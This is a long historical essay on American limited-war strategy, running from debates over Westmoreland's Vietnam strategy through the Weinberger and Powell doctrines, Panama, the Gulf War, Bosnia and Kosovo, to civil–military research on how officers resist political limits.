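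Westmoreland's defenders answer that he could not ignore the enemy's large units. In late 1964 he had urged the South Vietnamese to split their forces into small groups to patrol and protect one province. This worked until two Viet Cong regiments came out of the hills that November and destroyed the groups one after another. Andrade concludes that the communists combined guerrillas and large units so well that a strategy aimed at only one was bound to fail.

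Rosen takes a position between these camps. He accepts that a limited war needs political limits, and he agrees with Westmoreland that the large units were a threat. But he thinks Westmoreland learned the wrong lesson from 1964. Large American operations took so long to prepare that the enemy usually left first, and a villager's report took three days on average to reach anyone who could act on it. Rosen would have sent out small patrols and reinforced them quickly by helicopter when they found the enemy. General Julian Ewell, who commanded a division in the Mekong Delta, found that he could stop communist units from escaping once he cut his reaction time from an hour to ten minutes.

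By 1967 the Army had enough helicopters and aircraft for widespread small-unit operations, but Westmoreland never again advocated them on a large scale. Rosen thinks Westmoreland was afraid of losing a patrol, and notes how often he boasts in his memoir that no sizeable American unit suffered a serious setback. Ewell's success is encouraging but limited evidence, since he was fighting guerrillas in 1969, after the communists had lost heavily in the 1968 offensives. The Marines had used similar methods against North Vietnamese units farther north, but also in only part of the country.

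Rosen also blames the civilians, but for failing to limit the war clearly rather than for limiting it. In March 1965 Maxwell Taylor, by then ambassador in Saigon, asked what strategy the arriving troops should follow. He proposed a 60-day trial to see whether Marines could adapt to fighting guerrillas before more troops came. Washington didn't answer his questions, and within a month it authorised 82,000 troops. For the next two years Johnson neither gave Westmoreland a precise mission nor told him how many men he could have, while McNamara demanded line-by-line justifications of Westmoreland's requests.

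Late in 1967 Westmoreland finally learned that he would get no more than about 525,000 men. He disliked the ceiling, but he then began a serious effort to hand more of the fighting to the South Vietnamese, which he called the only viable strategy if policy did not change. Rosen takes this as evidence that a commander can plan better under a firm limit than under a vague promise of whatever he needs. This is only one case, and Westmoreland might have planned even better with more troops. But it does not fit well with the general rule that political limits spoil strategy, because the uncertainty seems to have done more harm than the limit.

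Caverley disagrees with Krepinevich about who chose the firepower, arguing that the civilians in Johnson's administration preferred it because it burdened ordinary voters less than a war that used more soldiers. In his theory, the voter in the middle of the income scale pays a fairly small share of the taxes that buy aircraft and shells, but members of that voter's family can still be drafted. That voter may reasonably prefer a war fought with expensive weapons, even if it is less likely to succeed. Caverley compares the voter to a driver who parks on the street because he has theft insurance.

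He has good evidence that officials knew what they were doing. In March 1964 McNamara described a sound plan for protecting villages and extending control outward from secure areas. By late 1966 McNamara was telling Westmoreland that he would approve anything that let American money and South Vietnamese manpower "substitute for U.S. blood". In August 1966 Westmoreland proposed giving a significant number of American battalions to pacification, the work of securing villages and winning over their people. Taylor, by then advising Johnson, told the president that this might shorten the war but would raise American casualties. Johnson had his staff reply so that Westmoreland would not assume he had approval. When Westmoreland asked for 200,000 more men in March 1967, McNaughton advised against it, partly because some of the new men would free other troops for pacification.

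These documents count against Krepinevich's view that the Army was narrow-minded and civilians failed to correct it. But they don't entirely clear Westmoreland, because how he used the troops he already had is stronger evidence of what he wanted than a written proposal. Rosen finds that he consistently refused to put much of his force into small-unit patrols, and large sweeps remained the norm through 1968.

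The evidence for the part of Caverley's theory about income is weaker. In a June 1965 poll, 58 percent wanted to keep bombing the North, but only 23 percent wanted to take the ground war there. In 1967, 31 percent said casualties troubled them most, and only 7 percent said the cost. Any public that dislikes casualties might answer this way, whatever its income. Caverley also finds that richer people who opposed a war tax were less likely to change their minds, but the effect is small and few polls asked about the tax.

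Summers and Caverley both think civilians largely set the ground strategy, but Summers says they pushed the Army toward counterinsurgency and Caverley says they steered it away. They disagree partly because they define counterinsurgency differently. Summers counted search and destroy as an intense form of it, while Caverley reserves the term for protecting the population with large numbers of troops. If Caverley is right, Johnson did restrict the war in the South, mainly by holding down American manpower and casualties. Officers who complained about the rules for bombing Hanoi seldom complained about these limits on the ground war.

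### Recent books and what evidence can settle

Recent books have continued the argument. Max Boot's *The Road Not Taken* (2018) is a biography of Edward Lansdale, an Air Force officer and CIA operative who advised Diem in the 1950s. Boot thinks South Vietnam might have become viable if Washington had followed Lansdale's advice about winning over the population. Moyar's *Triumph Regained* (2022) carries his history through 1968 and defends Westmoreland's attacks on large communist units. Geoffrey Wawro's *The Vietnam War* (2024) takes the orthodox side and treats the war as doomed from the start. Boot favors more political work and Moyar more fighting, so the revisionists are no closer to agreement than they were in the 1980s.

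Kort concedes that revisionists have the harder job, because they have to explain how a different war would have gone, which nobody can prove. But historians who say no strategy could have worked are also making a claim about wars that nobody fought, and they need evidence for it too.

That evidence is strongest for policies that were seriously tried. The United States pursued attrition inside South Vietnam for three years, with half a million American troops there by the end, and the replacement figures show that it was not working. Historians can also test whether an untried plan was practical by estimating how many tons Route 9 could carry, or how many battalions a line across Laos would have needed. A plan that fails such a test can be rejected, but passing would show only that the Army could have built the line.

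It is much harder to know how Hanoi would have responded. Its leaders might have given up, waited, or put more effort into supply routes through Cambodia and by sea, and the party records that could narrow the possibilities remain largely closed. Chinese records have helped more, but a promise made in June 1965 can't show what Mao would have done if an American army had approached his border.

Walton, like Johnson, defines victory as the long-term independence of South Vietnam. By that definition, even a successful line across Laos would have been only a first step. A government in Saigon would still have had to use the time to become strong enough to last. Whether one could have done so may never be settled, because the answer depends on decades of South Vietnamese politics that never happened.

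## The Weinberger and Powell doctrines, 1984–1999

In November 1984 Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's secretary of defense, proposed six tests that any future war should pass before American troops fought in it. The tests owed at least as much to a recent failure in Lebanon as to Vietnam. Weinberger could draw a lesson from Vietnam without settling whether that war had been winnable.

### Beirut and the quarrel with Shultz

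In 1982 Reagan sent about 1,200 marines to the Beirut airport as part of a peacekeeping force during Lebanon's civil war. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Weinberger Doctrine* (2014), a history by a firm supporter of the doctrine, reports that the State Department and the National Security Council staff urged the deployment. Weinberger and General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, advised against it. They complained that the marines had no defined objective and no mission except to be present. On 23 October 1983 a truck bomb at the marines' barracks killed 241 Americans. Reagan later withdrew the remaining marines over the objections of his secretary of state, George Shultz.

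Shultz drew a different lesson from Beirut. In October 1984 he said the United States had to be able to strike back at terrorists without a new national debate each time, and must not become "the Hamlet of nations". Weinberger gave his speech a month later, and in December Shultz answered it without naming him. "Diplomacy not backed by strength will always be ineffectual at best, dangerous at worst," he said, in a passage quoted in *Defining Moment* (Blechman and Wittes, 2000). He also thought no government could be sure of public support in advance, and that support would come if the action suited American interests and values. In his memoirs he called Weinberger's tests "the Vietnam syndrome in spades", using a common name for the reluctance to fight that followed the defeat.

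Shultz and Weinberger disagreed more about when to use force than about how to use it. Shultz wanted to threaten force, and use a little of it, while diplomats were still negotiating. Weinberger wanted to hold it back until diplomacy had failed, and accused Shultz of wanting combat troops for "fuzzy diplomatic objectives".

Beirut is good evidence for Weinberger's view of unclear missions, but much weaker evidence about limits like those on bombing North Vietnam. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Use of Force* (1999) notes that the deployment's rules restricted how the marines could defend themselves, and looser rules might have saved lives. But nobody could say what the marines' goal was, and looser rules would not have changed that. In Vietnam, Johnson had given his commanders a goal but withheld some of the means to achieve it.

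### What the six tests allow

Weinberger's *The Uses of Military Power* (1984), a speech to the National Press Club in Washington, set out the tests in this order:

1. The particular engagement should be vital to the national interest of the United States or its allies.
2. Troops should go "wholeheartedly, and with the clear intention of winning". A government unwilling to commit the necessary forces should commit none.
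3. The government should have clearly defined political and military objectives, know precisely how its forces can achieve them, and send the forces needed.
4. It should keep reassessing whether the forces still match the objectives, and whether the conflict is still in the national interest.
5. Before the fighting starts, there should be "some reasonable assurance" of support from the public and Congress.
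6. Combat should be a last resort.

Weinberger added an often forgotten qualification to the test about winning. If a situation "requires only limited force to win our objectives", he said, the United States should not hesitate to send forces of that size. His example was the Rhineland, the German region that Hitler remilitarized in 1936, where he thought small combat forces could perhaps have prevented the Second World War. When *The Use of Force* reprinted the tests in 1999, it replaced this passage with an ellipsis. The same magazine's shortened version of the Stennis report had also dropped qualifications, and both cuts make the texts look less tolerant of limits than they were.

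Weinberger made his best-known remark about Vietnam while discussing public support. He said a government cannot fight Congress at home while asking troops to win abroad or, as in Vietnam, "in effect asking our troops not to win, but just to be there". That description fits Beirut better than Vietnam, because Johnson's strategy of attrition was meant to win, though it failed. The remark still has some truth, since Johnson went two years without giving Westmoreland a precise mission.

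In the speech, Weinberger did not mention bombing targets, the border sanctuaries or the authority of generals, nor did he argue that the restrictions in Vietnam were severe or that the United States would have won without them. He told leaders to stay out of a war unless they would commit what the objective required, whereas the tied-hands argument is that they should lift their restrictions once a war has begun. By Weinberger's standard, a president who would not risk war with China for South Vietnam should have chosen a smaller aim or not fought. The Never-Again Club had taken a similar position in the 1950s.

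The tests probably would not have kept Johnson out of Vietnam. J. William Fulbright, a former chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, and the professor Seth Tillman called them "so broad and subjective" that they would hardly have been a serious obstacle. Johnson's officials thought the interest was vital, and in June 1965 a majority of the public wanted to keep bombing North Vietnam. His hardest requirement would probably have been knowing precisely how the troops could achieve the objective. In March 1965, Washington had left Maxwell Taylor's questions about that unanswered.

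Two days after the speech, a Washington Post editorial named the "Weinberger Doctrine" and called it a distillation of the post-Vietnam consensus. Other commentators were mostly scornful. The columnist William Safire wrote that Weinberger would fight only the "fun wars". William F. Buckley Jr. made a better objection, quoted in Kathy Johnson's *The Post-Cold War Era and The Weinberger Doctrine* (1994). He argued that popular support depends on success, so nobody can secure it beforehand, and that the country has to attempt a truly vital mission even at the risk of failure. Johnson, an Air Force lieutenant colonel, also found that officers defended the doctrine, as did liberals who hoped it would restrain the use of force, though the two groups seldom agreed.

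She herself argues that Weinberger ignored cases in which a government wants to influence another government's behaviour rather than win a war. She adds that a well-planned limited action can sometimes prevent a larger war, but Weinberger had used the Rhineland to make the same point. His real disagreement with Shultz was over using troops as a "regular and customary part of our diplomatic efforts", which Weinberger opposed.

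### Powell's questions

General Colin Powell was Weinberger's military assistant in 1984 and read a draft of the speech. He became chairman of the Joint Chiefs in 1989. The military analyst Edward Luttwak was among the first to write of a "Powell Doctrine", in November 1992. He meant the term as an insult and called the doctrine "an extreme case of bureaucratic self-protection". Powell usually spoke of "decisive military means". His official strategy of 1992 included a concept called Decisive Force. Hoffman's *Decisive Force* (1994) sums up the concept as assembling the necessary forces and overwhelming an opponent quickly.

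Powell's fullest public statement was his article *U.S. Forces* (1992) in Foreign Affairs. He denied that there was any fixed set of rules for using force and said that creating one would be dangerous, because an enemy who knew the rules would be less uncertain about what the United States intended. He also argued that no one can write rules for every circumstance in advance, and compared fixed rules to a plan to always leave a burning building by the elevator, even if the elevator is on fire.

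Powell offered questions to ask before using force, rather than rules. Is the political objective important, clearly defined and understood? Have nonviolent means failed? Will force achieve the objective, and at what cost? Has anyone analysed the gains and risks? How might the situation develop after force has changed it?

Powell's conditions differed from Weinberger's, although *The Weinberger Doctrine* claims that Powell agreed with him on all points and added no conditions except, perhaps, overwhelming strength. Powell asked whether an objective was "important", where Weinberger had said "vital". His list contains no question about public support. His question about what would happen afterwards has no counterpart in Weinberger's tests, and he used it to explain why American troops had not gone on to Baghdad.

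Critics remember Powell's warning about experts who say that a crisis needs only "a little surgical bombing or a limited attack". When the attack fails, he wrote, new experts propose a little more. Powell was objecting to gradualism, in which leaders choose a small step without knowing whether it can work and then treat its failure as a reason for another. He did not object to a small operation that could achieve its purpose. In the same article he praised the use of limited force to protect the Philippine government, and accepted that the objective may be "something short of winning", as in the American air strikes on Libya in 1986. In such cases, he wrote, forces should achieve the objective swiftly and efficiently.

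The Libyan example fits the rest of the article less well than he admitted. He did not say what the strikes were meant to achieve or how anyone could tell whether they had succeeded. The standard of clear and measurable aims is hard to apply to an attack meant to change a government's future behaviour.

| Way of using force | Weinberger, 1984 | Powell, 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| For a limited aim | Accepts, if the aim is clear and the interest vital | Accepts, including aims short of winning |
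| With a small force | Accepts, if it is enough | Accepts, if it is enough |
| In gradual steps | Rejects, as nearly always too little | Rejects, as historically tragic |
| With no clear mission | Rejects | Rejects, citing Beirut |
| For a lesser interest | Rejects | Leaves open |

Both men therefore mostly rejected unclear aims and gradualism, and a government can avoid both and still fight a limited war. Two parts of Weinberger's speech go further. He required a vital interest, which ruled out many small wars, since states often limit a war because they have only a limited interest in it. He also said that troops should fight "with the sole object of winning" and for as long as it took. Read strictly, that rules out the kind of bargain that Osgood thought would end most limited wars. But when Weinberger allowed for limited force, he spoke only of winning "our objectives", and by that measure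 Truman could have claimed to win in Korea by preserving the South.

Neither Weinberger nor Powell gave much guidance on the problem Truman and Johnson had faced, which was that the force needed to win might start a much larger war. Powell's question about gains and risks at least covers this problem. Weinberger's tests imply staying out of such a war, which doesn't help a president whose war has already grown.

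Responsible Statecraft (2021) repeats a story that Powell kept this line, attributed to the Greek historian Thucydides, under the glass on his desk: "Of all manifestations of power, restraint impresses men most." Powell mostly practised restraint in deciding whether to go to war and was less inclined to limit force once a war had begun.

Hoffman, a Marine reserve officer, judged the lessons behind Decisive Force "at best" oversimplified. He still thought Decisive Force was useful as a declared policy because it could deter enemies and strengthen diplomacy. But he did not think it suited every conflict, and he suggested that fighting insurgents might call for more restraint and persistence and less violence. Krepinevich had made much the same argument about the villages of South Vietnam.

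### Panama and the Gulf War

Blechman and Wittes studied eight cases between 1989 and 1996 in which American presidents threatened force or used it in limited ways for political ends. They thought Weinberger's ideas had done some harm in the first case, Panama. In 1989 President George H. W. Bush wanted the country's dictator, Manuel Noriega, to give up power, but his government never plainly threatened to invade or set a deadline. It assembled the invasion force in secret, which Blechman and Wittes attributed to Weinberger's maxims. Noriega had no clear threat to consider until it was too late.

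An ultimatum might have made the invasion of Panama in December 1989 unnecessary, but it might also have deprived the attackers of surprise. Noriega had little reason to step down because he was under indictment in the United States. Powell blamed the limited military moves of 1988 and 1989, which he thought had probably confirmed Noriega's belief that Washington lacked resolve.

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. Two hours after the air attack on Iraqi forces began on 16 January 1991, Bush promised in his *Address to the Nation Announcing Allied Military Action in the Persian Gulf* (1991) that this would not be another Vietnam and that American troops would not have to fight "with one hand tied behind their back". He also said, "Our goal is not the conquest of Iraq. It is the liberation of Kuwait."

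Bush could promise both because he had limited the war's aim but not the force needed to achieve it. He told his commanders to take every necessary step to win quickly, and gave them about half a million American troops. He stopped the war once Iraq's army had left Kuwait. By Osgood's definition this was a limited war, since Bush sought far less than Iraq's complete submission. Supporters of Weinberger's doctrine also regard it as the war that followed his tests exactly.

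Politics had shaped the limits on the war. Blechman and Wittes point out that the United States never threatened to overthrow Iraq's ruler, Saddam Hussein, partly because the Arab members of the coalition would not or could not support it. Secretary of Defense Richard Cheney believed Saddam had counted on those countries leaving if the Americans fought inside Iraq. If Bush had adopted a wider aim, he could therefore have lost some of the allies he needed to expel Iraq from Kuwait.

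Powell defended the decision not to take Baghdad by questioning what it would have achieved. He argued that Saddam might have escaped, and that even if he had been captured, the United States would have suffered many more casualties and had to keep large occupation forces in Iraq for years. The occupation that followed the 2003 invasion supports his estimate of the casualties and of how long troops would have to stay.

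Stopping left Saddam in power, and for years afterwards American aircraft enforced no-fly zones over parts of Iraq. Bill Clinton, Bush's successor, ordered two rounds of cruise missile strikes in his first term and sent troops to the Gulf in 1994 when Iraqi tanks moved toward Kuwait. Blechman and Wittes judge most of these actions individually successful but the overall policy a strategic failure, because it only contained Saddam. So a war fought with decisive force led to years of the small, repeated uses of force that Powell disliked. He may still have been right about Baghdad, because both options had serious drawbacks.

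*George H.W. Bush Proclaims a Cure for the Vietnam Syndrome* records Bush's declaration after the victory that "the specter of Vietnam has been buried forever" in the desert. The war showed that a president could give his commanders ample means and still limit his aims, but it is poor evidence that freer bombing would have won in Vietnam. Unlike the guerrillas of 1965, the Iraqi army stood in open desert and depended on heavy equipment. Bush also had far less reason to fear a wider war than Johnson had, because the Cold War was ending.

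### Bosnia and the "limited objectives" school

War broke out in Bosnia, a former Yugoslav republic, in 1992. Bosnian Serb forces drove other ethnic groups from their homes and besieged Sarajevo, the capital. That summer Bush's administration refused to order air strikes, which provoked the best-known attack on Powell's advice.

Les Aspin, the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, divided opinion on the use of force into two schools. The "all-or-nothing" school, he said, opposed using force unless the country was ready to "put the pedal to the floor". He preferred the "limited objectives" school, which would use a little force to change an opponent's behaviour. *Tinkering With Deadly Force* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1993) quotes him explaining that this would usually mean air strikes in one place to influence what someone did in another.

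That is close to Schelling's account of bombing as a message, and Aspin needed to explain why it would work better than it had in Vietnam. According to the Los Angeles Times (1993), he argued that the end of the Cold War had made a small intervention less likely to grow into a large one, and that weapons had become much more accurate. He also thought the United States could pull back from a limited engagement without much risk. The end of the Cold War addresses Johnson's main fear, but accuracy does not solve the harder problem, because a bomb can hit its target without making anyone give in.

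Clinton took office in January 1993 with Aspin as defense secretary and Madeleine Albright as ambassador to the United Nations. Albright asked Powell what the point was of having "this superb military that you're always talking about" if the country could not use it. Powell retired that autumn. General John Shalikashvili, who succeeded him, said he had no right to put up a sign reading "I'm sorry—we only do the big ones."

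In October 1993, 18 American soldiers died in Somalia during the hunt for the warlord Mohamed Farah Aideed. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Soft Power* (1994) blamed Aspin's approach and called the operation a field test of "limited objectives". But it was Bush who had sent the troops, to protect food deliveries. Kathy Johnson describes how the mission then changed from relief to restoring order, to building a state, and finally to hunting Aideed. Blechman and Wittes blame inattention among political leaders. Somalia therefore supports Weinberger's advice to keep reassessing a mission, but it is a poor test of whether small, well-defined operations can work.

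Somalia also damaged Aspin's argument that the United States could pull back with little harm to itself. Aideed had told an American envoy, "We have studied Vietnam and Lebanon and know how to get rid of Americans." He was right, and Blechman and Wittes think the American withdrawal led other leaders to doubt later threats. Weinberger could have cited this as a reason not to send troops unless the country was willing to keep them there, and Shultz might have replied that enemies also notice when a country is afraid to act.

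Aspin's successor, William Perry, tried to combine the two schools. In *The Ethical Use of Military Force*, a 1995 lecture, Perry distinguished three reasons for using force: vital interests, important but not vital interests, and humanitarian crises. For important interests, he said, the use of force should be "selective and limited", with its cost in proportion to the interest at stake. Stevenson (1996), in *The Evolving Clinton Doctrine on the Use of Force*, finds that Clinton's criteria came largely from Powell's, with changes after Somalia. Clinton's officials kept overwhelming force for vital interests and added limited means for lesser ones.

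Perry put Bosnia in the middle category. He refused to send combat troops to end the war, because the American stake did not justify the massive casualties he expected, but he supported using forces to contain the war and reduce the suffering. Powell might have agreed with the first decision. On the second, he would have asked what the forces were supposed to achieve and how anyone would know when they had achieved it.

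A few months later NATO, the American-led alliance, bombed the Bosnian Serbs. Officials told The New York Times that the idea was to "drop a few bombs and see what happens", which closely resembled what Powell had warned against. Brookings' *The Use and Abuse of Military Force* describes a more definite purpose, to weaken the Serbs and get them to sign a peace agreement. They signed one that year, though the bombing was not the only cause, because Croatian and Bosnian government troops were also taking territory from them. Still, a limited attack had helped to end a war without growing into a larger one, which counts against Powell's warning as a general rule.

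### Kosovo

Kosovo was a Serbian province where most people were ethnic Albanians. In March 1999, after Yugoslav president Slobodan Milosevic rejected a peace plan, NATO began bombing to stop his forces' attacks on the Albanians. Clinton said the strikes would show that NATO was serious, deter Milosevic from further attacks and damage his ability to make war. Link (1999), in *Testimony before the House Armed Services Committee*, objected that by telling the public he did not intend to send ground troops, Clinton had also told Milosevic.

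Michael Short, the American general in charge of the bombing, described the planning in Frontline's *General Michael C. Short*. NATO approved a five-phase campaign, with an ultimatum after each phase. Except for air defences, targets in and around Belgrade, the capital, were off limits until the third phase. The plan resembled the graduated campaign that Huggins derived from Schelling.

Short wanted to attack Belgrade's air defences, electricity, bridges and military headquarters on the first night. His planners had found 250 to 300 sound military targets, and they took their plan to General Wesley Clark, NATO's supreme commander, three times. For political reasons, they received approval for about 90 targets for the first three nights. Short's superiors told him that Washington and some allies would not tolerate more than two or three nights of bombing.

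The bombing lasted 78 days. Any of NATO's 19 governments could veto a target, and CBS News reported that Short complained to the Senate that French vetoes had prolonged the war. Allied governments also pressed him to attack Serbian troops in Kosovo, and for about three weeks he had to send all his conventional aircraft there instead of to Belgrade. After American bombs hit the Chinese embassy by mistake, NATO drew a circle around the centre of Belgrade, similar to those Johnson had drawn around Hanoi, and allowed no more strikes inside it. When Short was allowed to attack the power grid, he first had to use weapons that cut the electricity only briefly. He called this sending a signal, and said he did not want to tell a pilot's wife that her husband had died to send one.

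The airmen imposed some limits themselves. Short, their commander, kept aircraft above 15,000 feet to protect them from guns and small missiles. In April, pilots mistook tractors pulling refugees for military trucks and bombed them. Short said that his own restrictions had made such a mistake inevitable, and he let the aircraft fly lower, accepting more danger to pilots to reduce the danger to civilians.

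Short, who had flown in Vietnam, said the war was on his mind "all the time". He recalled years of hesitant bombing until the B-52s went north "around January of 1973" and brought Hanoi to the table, though he admitted he was simplifying. The raids came in December 1972. Hanoi had already accepted nearly the same terms in October, so the part of the Vietnam record he found most convincing was among the weakest evidence for decisive force.

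In June Milosevic gave in, withdrawing his forces from Kosovo and letting a NATO-led force occupy it. According to Short's *Operation Allied Force from the Perspective of the NATO Air Commander*, NATO made more than 38,000 flights without losing a pilot. In their official *Kosovo After-Action Review*, Defense Secretary Cohen and Joint Chiefs chairman Shelton (1999) called the campaign "an overwhelming success".

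In *The Use of Force*, Weinberger says that NATO "did not go in to win" in Kosovo and that the war passed only his test of vital interest. He faulted NATO because Milosevic had stayed in power and kept his army's equipment, and because Kosovo had not become independent. But NATO had not gone to war to remove Milosevic or make Kosovo independent, and in 1984 Weinberger had asked for forces that matched the objectives. He also said he would not want to tell pilots to avoid barracks but allow them to hit ammunition dumps. That objection is much closer to the claim that leaders should not restrict operations at all than anything in his 1984 speech.

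General Joseph Ralston, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had flown 147 combat missions over Laos and North Vietnam. At the same event as Weinberger he agreed that the campaign had resembled Vietnam. NATO had even signalled which kinds of targets it would hit next, and the delays had given Milosevic time to move his resources. But Ralston thought gradualism might have worked this time, for reasons that had been missing in Vietnam:

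- Serbia had industry that bombing could disrupt.
- Milosevic faced political opposition at home and condemnation abroad.
- The Serbs could do little harm to NATO in return.
- Precision weapons had become far more effective.

Ralston still believed that a rapid, massive attack would be more efficient, but he expected political limits to become more common and concluded that the armed forces had a duty to prepare for campaigns that increase pressure in steps. Few senior airmen of his generation had gone so far in treating restraint as a normal condition of planning.

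Two commanders disagreed about why Milosevic gave in, each crediting his own service. In Air Force Magazine's *Washington Watch*, Short credits the strikes in and around Belgrade and calls the attacks on troops in Kosovo largely a waste. An American corps commander, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine, called the presence of American ground troops in neighbouring Albania "a primary reason".

Kosovo shows that a campaign can begin lightly, escalate in steps under tight political limits and still achieve its aims, at least against a weak opponent, but not that gradualism was the better choice. Serbian forces were burning villages before the bombing and sped up their expulsions once it began, and more than a million people fled. A heavier attack at the start might have ended the war sooner, though Short did not promise that his own plan would directly stop the expulsions.

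NATO might never have agreed to that attack. If its members had faced a choice between Short's plan and no war, some might have chosen no war. Short thought the United States should have insisted beforehand on choosing the targets, since it would provide about 70 percent of the effort. He would have let governments that disapproved keep their own aircraft at home, but not stop anyone else's. This may be a sensible way to run an air force, but it asks 18 governments to share responsibility for a war while giving up their say in how to fight it. Short's greater skill at choosing targets doesn't settle whether they should agree to that.

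### Who loses options

Critics said both doctrines left presidents with too few choices. Aspin thought that the armed forces would fight "only very, very rarely" under the all-or-nothing rules, and that taxpayers might stop paying $250 billion a year for a military of so little use. The writer Max Boot called Powell's checklist "a recipe for inaction". Jeffrey Record, who taught at the Air War College, argued that great powers have always been prepared to fight over lesser interests, for example to show that their threats are credible.

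Defenders answered that officers do not decide which wars to fight. As *Tinkering With Deadly Force* puts it, "When the President tells the troops to go, they go." They argued that the tests protect a president's freedom, because getting into a fight is much easier than getting out of one. A president who starts with a small attack and no idea what comes next may soon have to choose between retreat and a much larger war, as Johnson had to by 1965.

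The record of the 1990s does not support the strongest version of the critics' charge. Blechman and Wittes concluded that events led presidents to adopt Shultz's approach more often than Weinberger's, and Clinton bombed in Bosnia and Kosovo despite the doctrine. Hoffman found no direct challenge to civilian control in Decisive Force, although he thought relations between officers and civilians were in quiet crisis, partly for other reasons.

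A milder version is harder to dismiss. Presidents depend on officers to tell them what a small operation could achieve and what a large one would require. If officers believe that small operations always fail, they may prepare few of them or describe them pessimistically, and a president can't easily tell a professional estimate from a preference. Officers are well placed to help answer Powell's questions about cost and consequences, but elected leaders should decide whether an objective is worth the cost. Perry, a civilian, weighed that for himself when he refused to send combat troops into Bosnia.

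## How officers resist political limits: what civil–military research found

Officers who dislike a policy rarely refuse an order. Brooks and Pion-Berlin (2022), in *Slow Rolls, Shoulder-Taps, and Coups*, collected examples of armed forces resisting political leaders in democracies and dictatorships, and open defiance was only one of many methods. In June 2020, for example, President Donald Trump raised the idea of sending 10,000 active-duty troops to confront protesters. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and Mark Esper, the defense secretary, told members of Congress about their concerns. Esper then publicly questioned the need for the troops, and Trump backed down. Trump apparently never ordered the deployment, so nobody seems to have disobeyed an order.

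Most research on such behaviour starts from a problem that Feaver (1996) sets out in *The Civil-military Problematique*. A country needs armed forces strong enough to do whatever its leaders ask, but obedient enough to do only what those leaders authorise.

### Two views of who should decide

In *The Soldier and the State* (1957), Samuel Huntington argued that political leaders should choose the ends of a war and that officers, as members of a profession with its own expertise, should decide how to fight it. Leaders leave officers alone in military matters, and in return officers obey and stay out of politics. Huntington called this "objective control", in contrast to "subjective control", in which a civilian group tries to make the armed forces share its politics.

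Huntington's theory supports the officers who complained about Vietnam less than it seems to, though they often sounded like him. He thought an officer had to carry out a policy even if he believed it would end in disaster. He made an exception for an order that is absurd by professional standards and has no political purpose, such as a ruler telling individual battalions when to retreat. Johnson's circles around Hanoi and Haiphong had a political purpose, because he drew them partly to avoid war with China. Even the rule about a single line of approach to the fuel depots was meant to spare populated areas.

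In *Supreme Command* (2002), Eliot Cohen rejects the division between political and military decisions. He describes four wartime leaders, Abraham Lincoln, Georges Clemenceau, Winston Churchill and David Ben-Gurion, who constantly questioned their generals and sometimes overruled them on military details. Cohen calls the right relationship an "unequal dialogue", in which both sides speak bluntly and the political leader has the last word. He argues that almost any military detail can have political consequences. He adds that generals often disagree, so a leader who defers to "the military" still has to choose which general to believe.

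Cohen thinks Johnson and McNamara controlled the war in Vietnam too little where it mattered. They picked bombing targets over lunch but hardly examined Westmoreland's ground strategy. Rosen's account of Taylor's unanswered questions in 1965 supports this view. Cohen's four cases are weaker evidence that intrusive leadership works in general, since he chose leaders who won. Hitler also overruled his generals on details, with terrible results for his army.

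An unequal dialogue also depends on what the officers contribute. Maurer (2018), an Army officer, compares the senior military adviser to a lawyer with a client, and considers what the adviser should ask civilian leaders when a war's legitimacy is in doubt.

### Feaver's model of delegation

Peter Feaver offers an explanation of what officers do, which is a different matter from what they should do. According to the Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld*, he points out that by many of Huntington's own measures American civilians did not adopt objective control during the Cold War, although the United States prevailed. In *Armed Servants* (2003) Feaver borrows a model from economics, in which a principal (here the political leader) hires an agent (the officer) who knows more about the job and may want something different. It works in five steps:

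1. The leader chooses a policy and delegates it to officers.
2. The leader decides how closely to watch them. Close monitoring takes time and staff, and it annoys people the leader needs.
3. The officers either "work", meaning that they do what the leader wants in the way the leader wants, or "shirk", meaning that they substitute their own preference. A general can shirk in this sense while working eighteen hours a day.
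4. If they shirk, the leader may find out. Closer monitoring makes this more likely.
5. A leader who finds out may punish them or may let it pass, since dismissing a popular general is costly.

In a simple version, an officer shirks when his gain from shirking is greater than the punishment he expects, or *G* > *d* × *p* × *C*. Here *G* is that gain, *d* is the chance he is caught, *p* is the chance he is punished if caught, and *C* is how severe the punishment would be for him.

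Suppose a president forbids bombing near a border and the commander would like to bomb there anyway. The numbers below are invented, with the cost of punishment fixed at 20:

| Situation | *G* | *d* | *p* | Expected punishment | Commander |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light monitoring | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.6 | Shirks |
| Close monitoring | 2 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 5.6 | Obeys |
| Close monitoring, but the president is afraid to punish | 2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1.4 | Shirks |
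| Close monitoring, and the commander thinks the limit is killing his pilots | 6 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 5.6 | Shirks |

Now suppose the burden of close monitoring on the president is 1 and the harm to him from a breach is 3. If he is willing to punish, monitoring is worth it, because he accepts a burden of 1 to avoid a harm of 3. If he isn't, he bears both, for a total of 4, and would have done better not to monitor unless catching one breach helps him stop the next.

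Feaver thinks American civil–military relations after the Cold War resembled that third row. Monitoring had become easier and officers had less reason to expect punishment, while the gap between what civilians asked for and what officers wanted had widened. The result was friction, as civilians monitored officers intrusively while officers shirked.

Presidents differ greatly in their willingness to punish officers. In *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment*, Bessner and Lorber (2012) compare two cases they regard as plain insubordination. Truman dismissed MacArthur, while Powell helped defeat Bill Clinton's plan to let gay people serve openly in the armed forces and still served out his term.

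An obvious weakness of the model is that nobody can observe *G*, so researchers can explain almost any breach afterwards by saying that the officer must have cared a lot. Officers also obey because they believe in civilian control, and would often do so if nobody were watching. The review essay *Agency Theory* summarises Michael Desch as arguing that civilian control is weakest when a country faces the least threat. That fits the quarrels of the 1990s better than MacArthur's in 1951.

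### When officers favour force

The fourth row of the table matters most for limited war, because it suggests that officers will resist limits hardest once their own people are dying. Richard Betts had found something similar before Feaver built his model. His *Soldiers, Statesmen, and Cold War Crises* (1977) drew on the advice that senior officers and civilian officials gave in twenty decisions about whether to intervene and ten about whether to escalate, in crises that included Korea, Berlin, Cuba and Vietnam.

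He found that officers were generally no more eager than civilians to go to war, and that Army chiefs were often more reluctant. Once American forces were fighting, however, officers usually wanted to use more force, sooner, than civilians did. Officers had the most influence when they advised against using force. A president could more easily overrule a general who wanted to attack than one who said an attack would fail.

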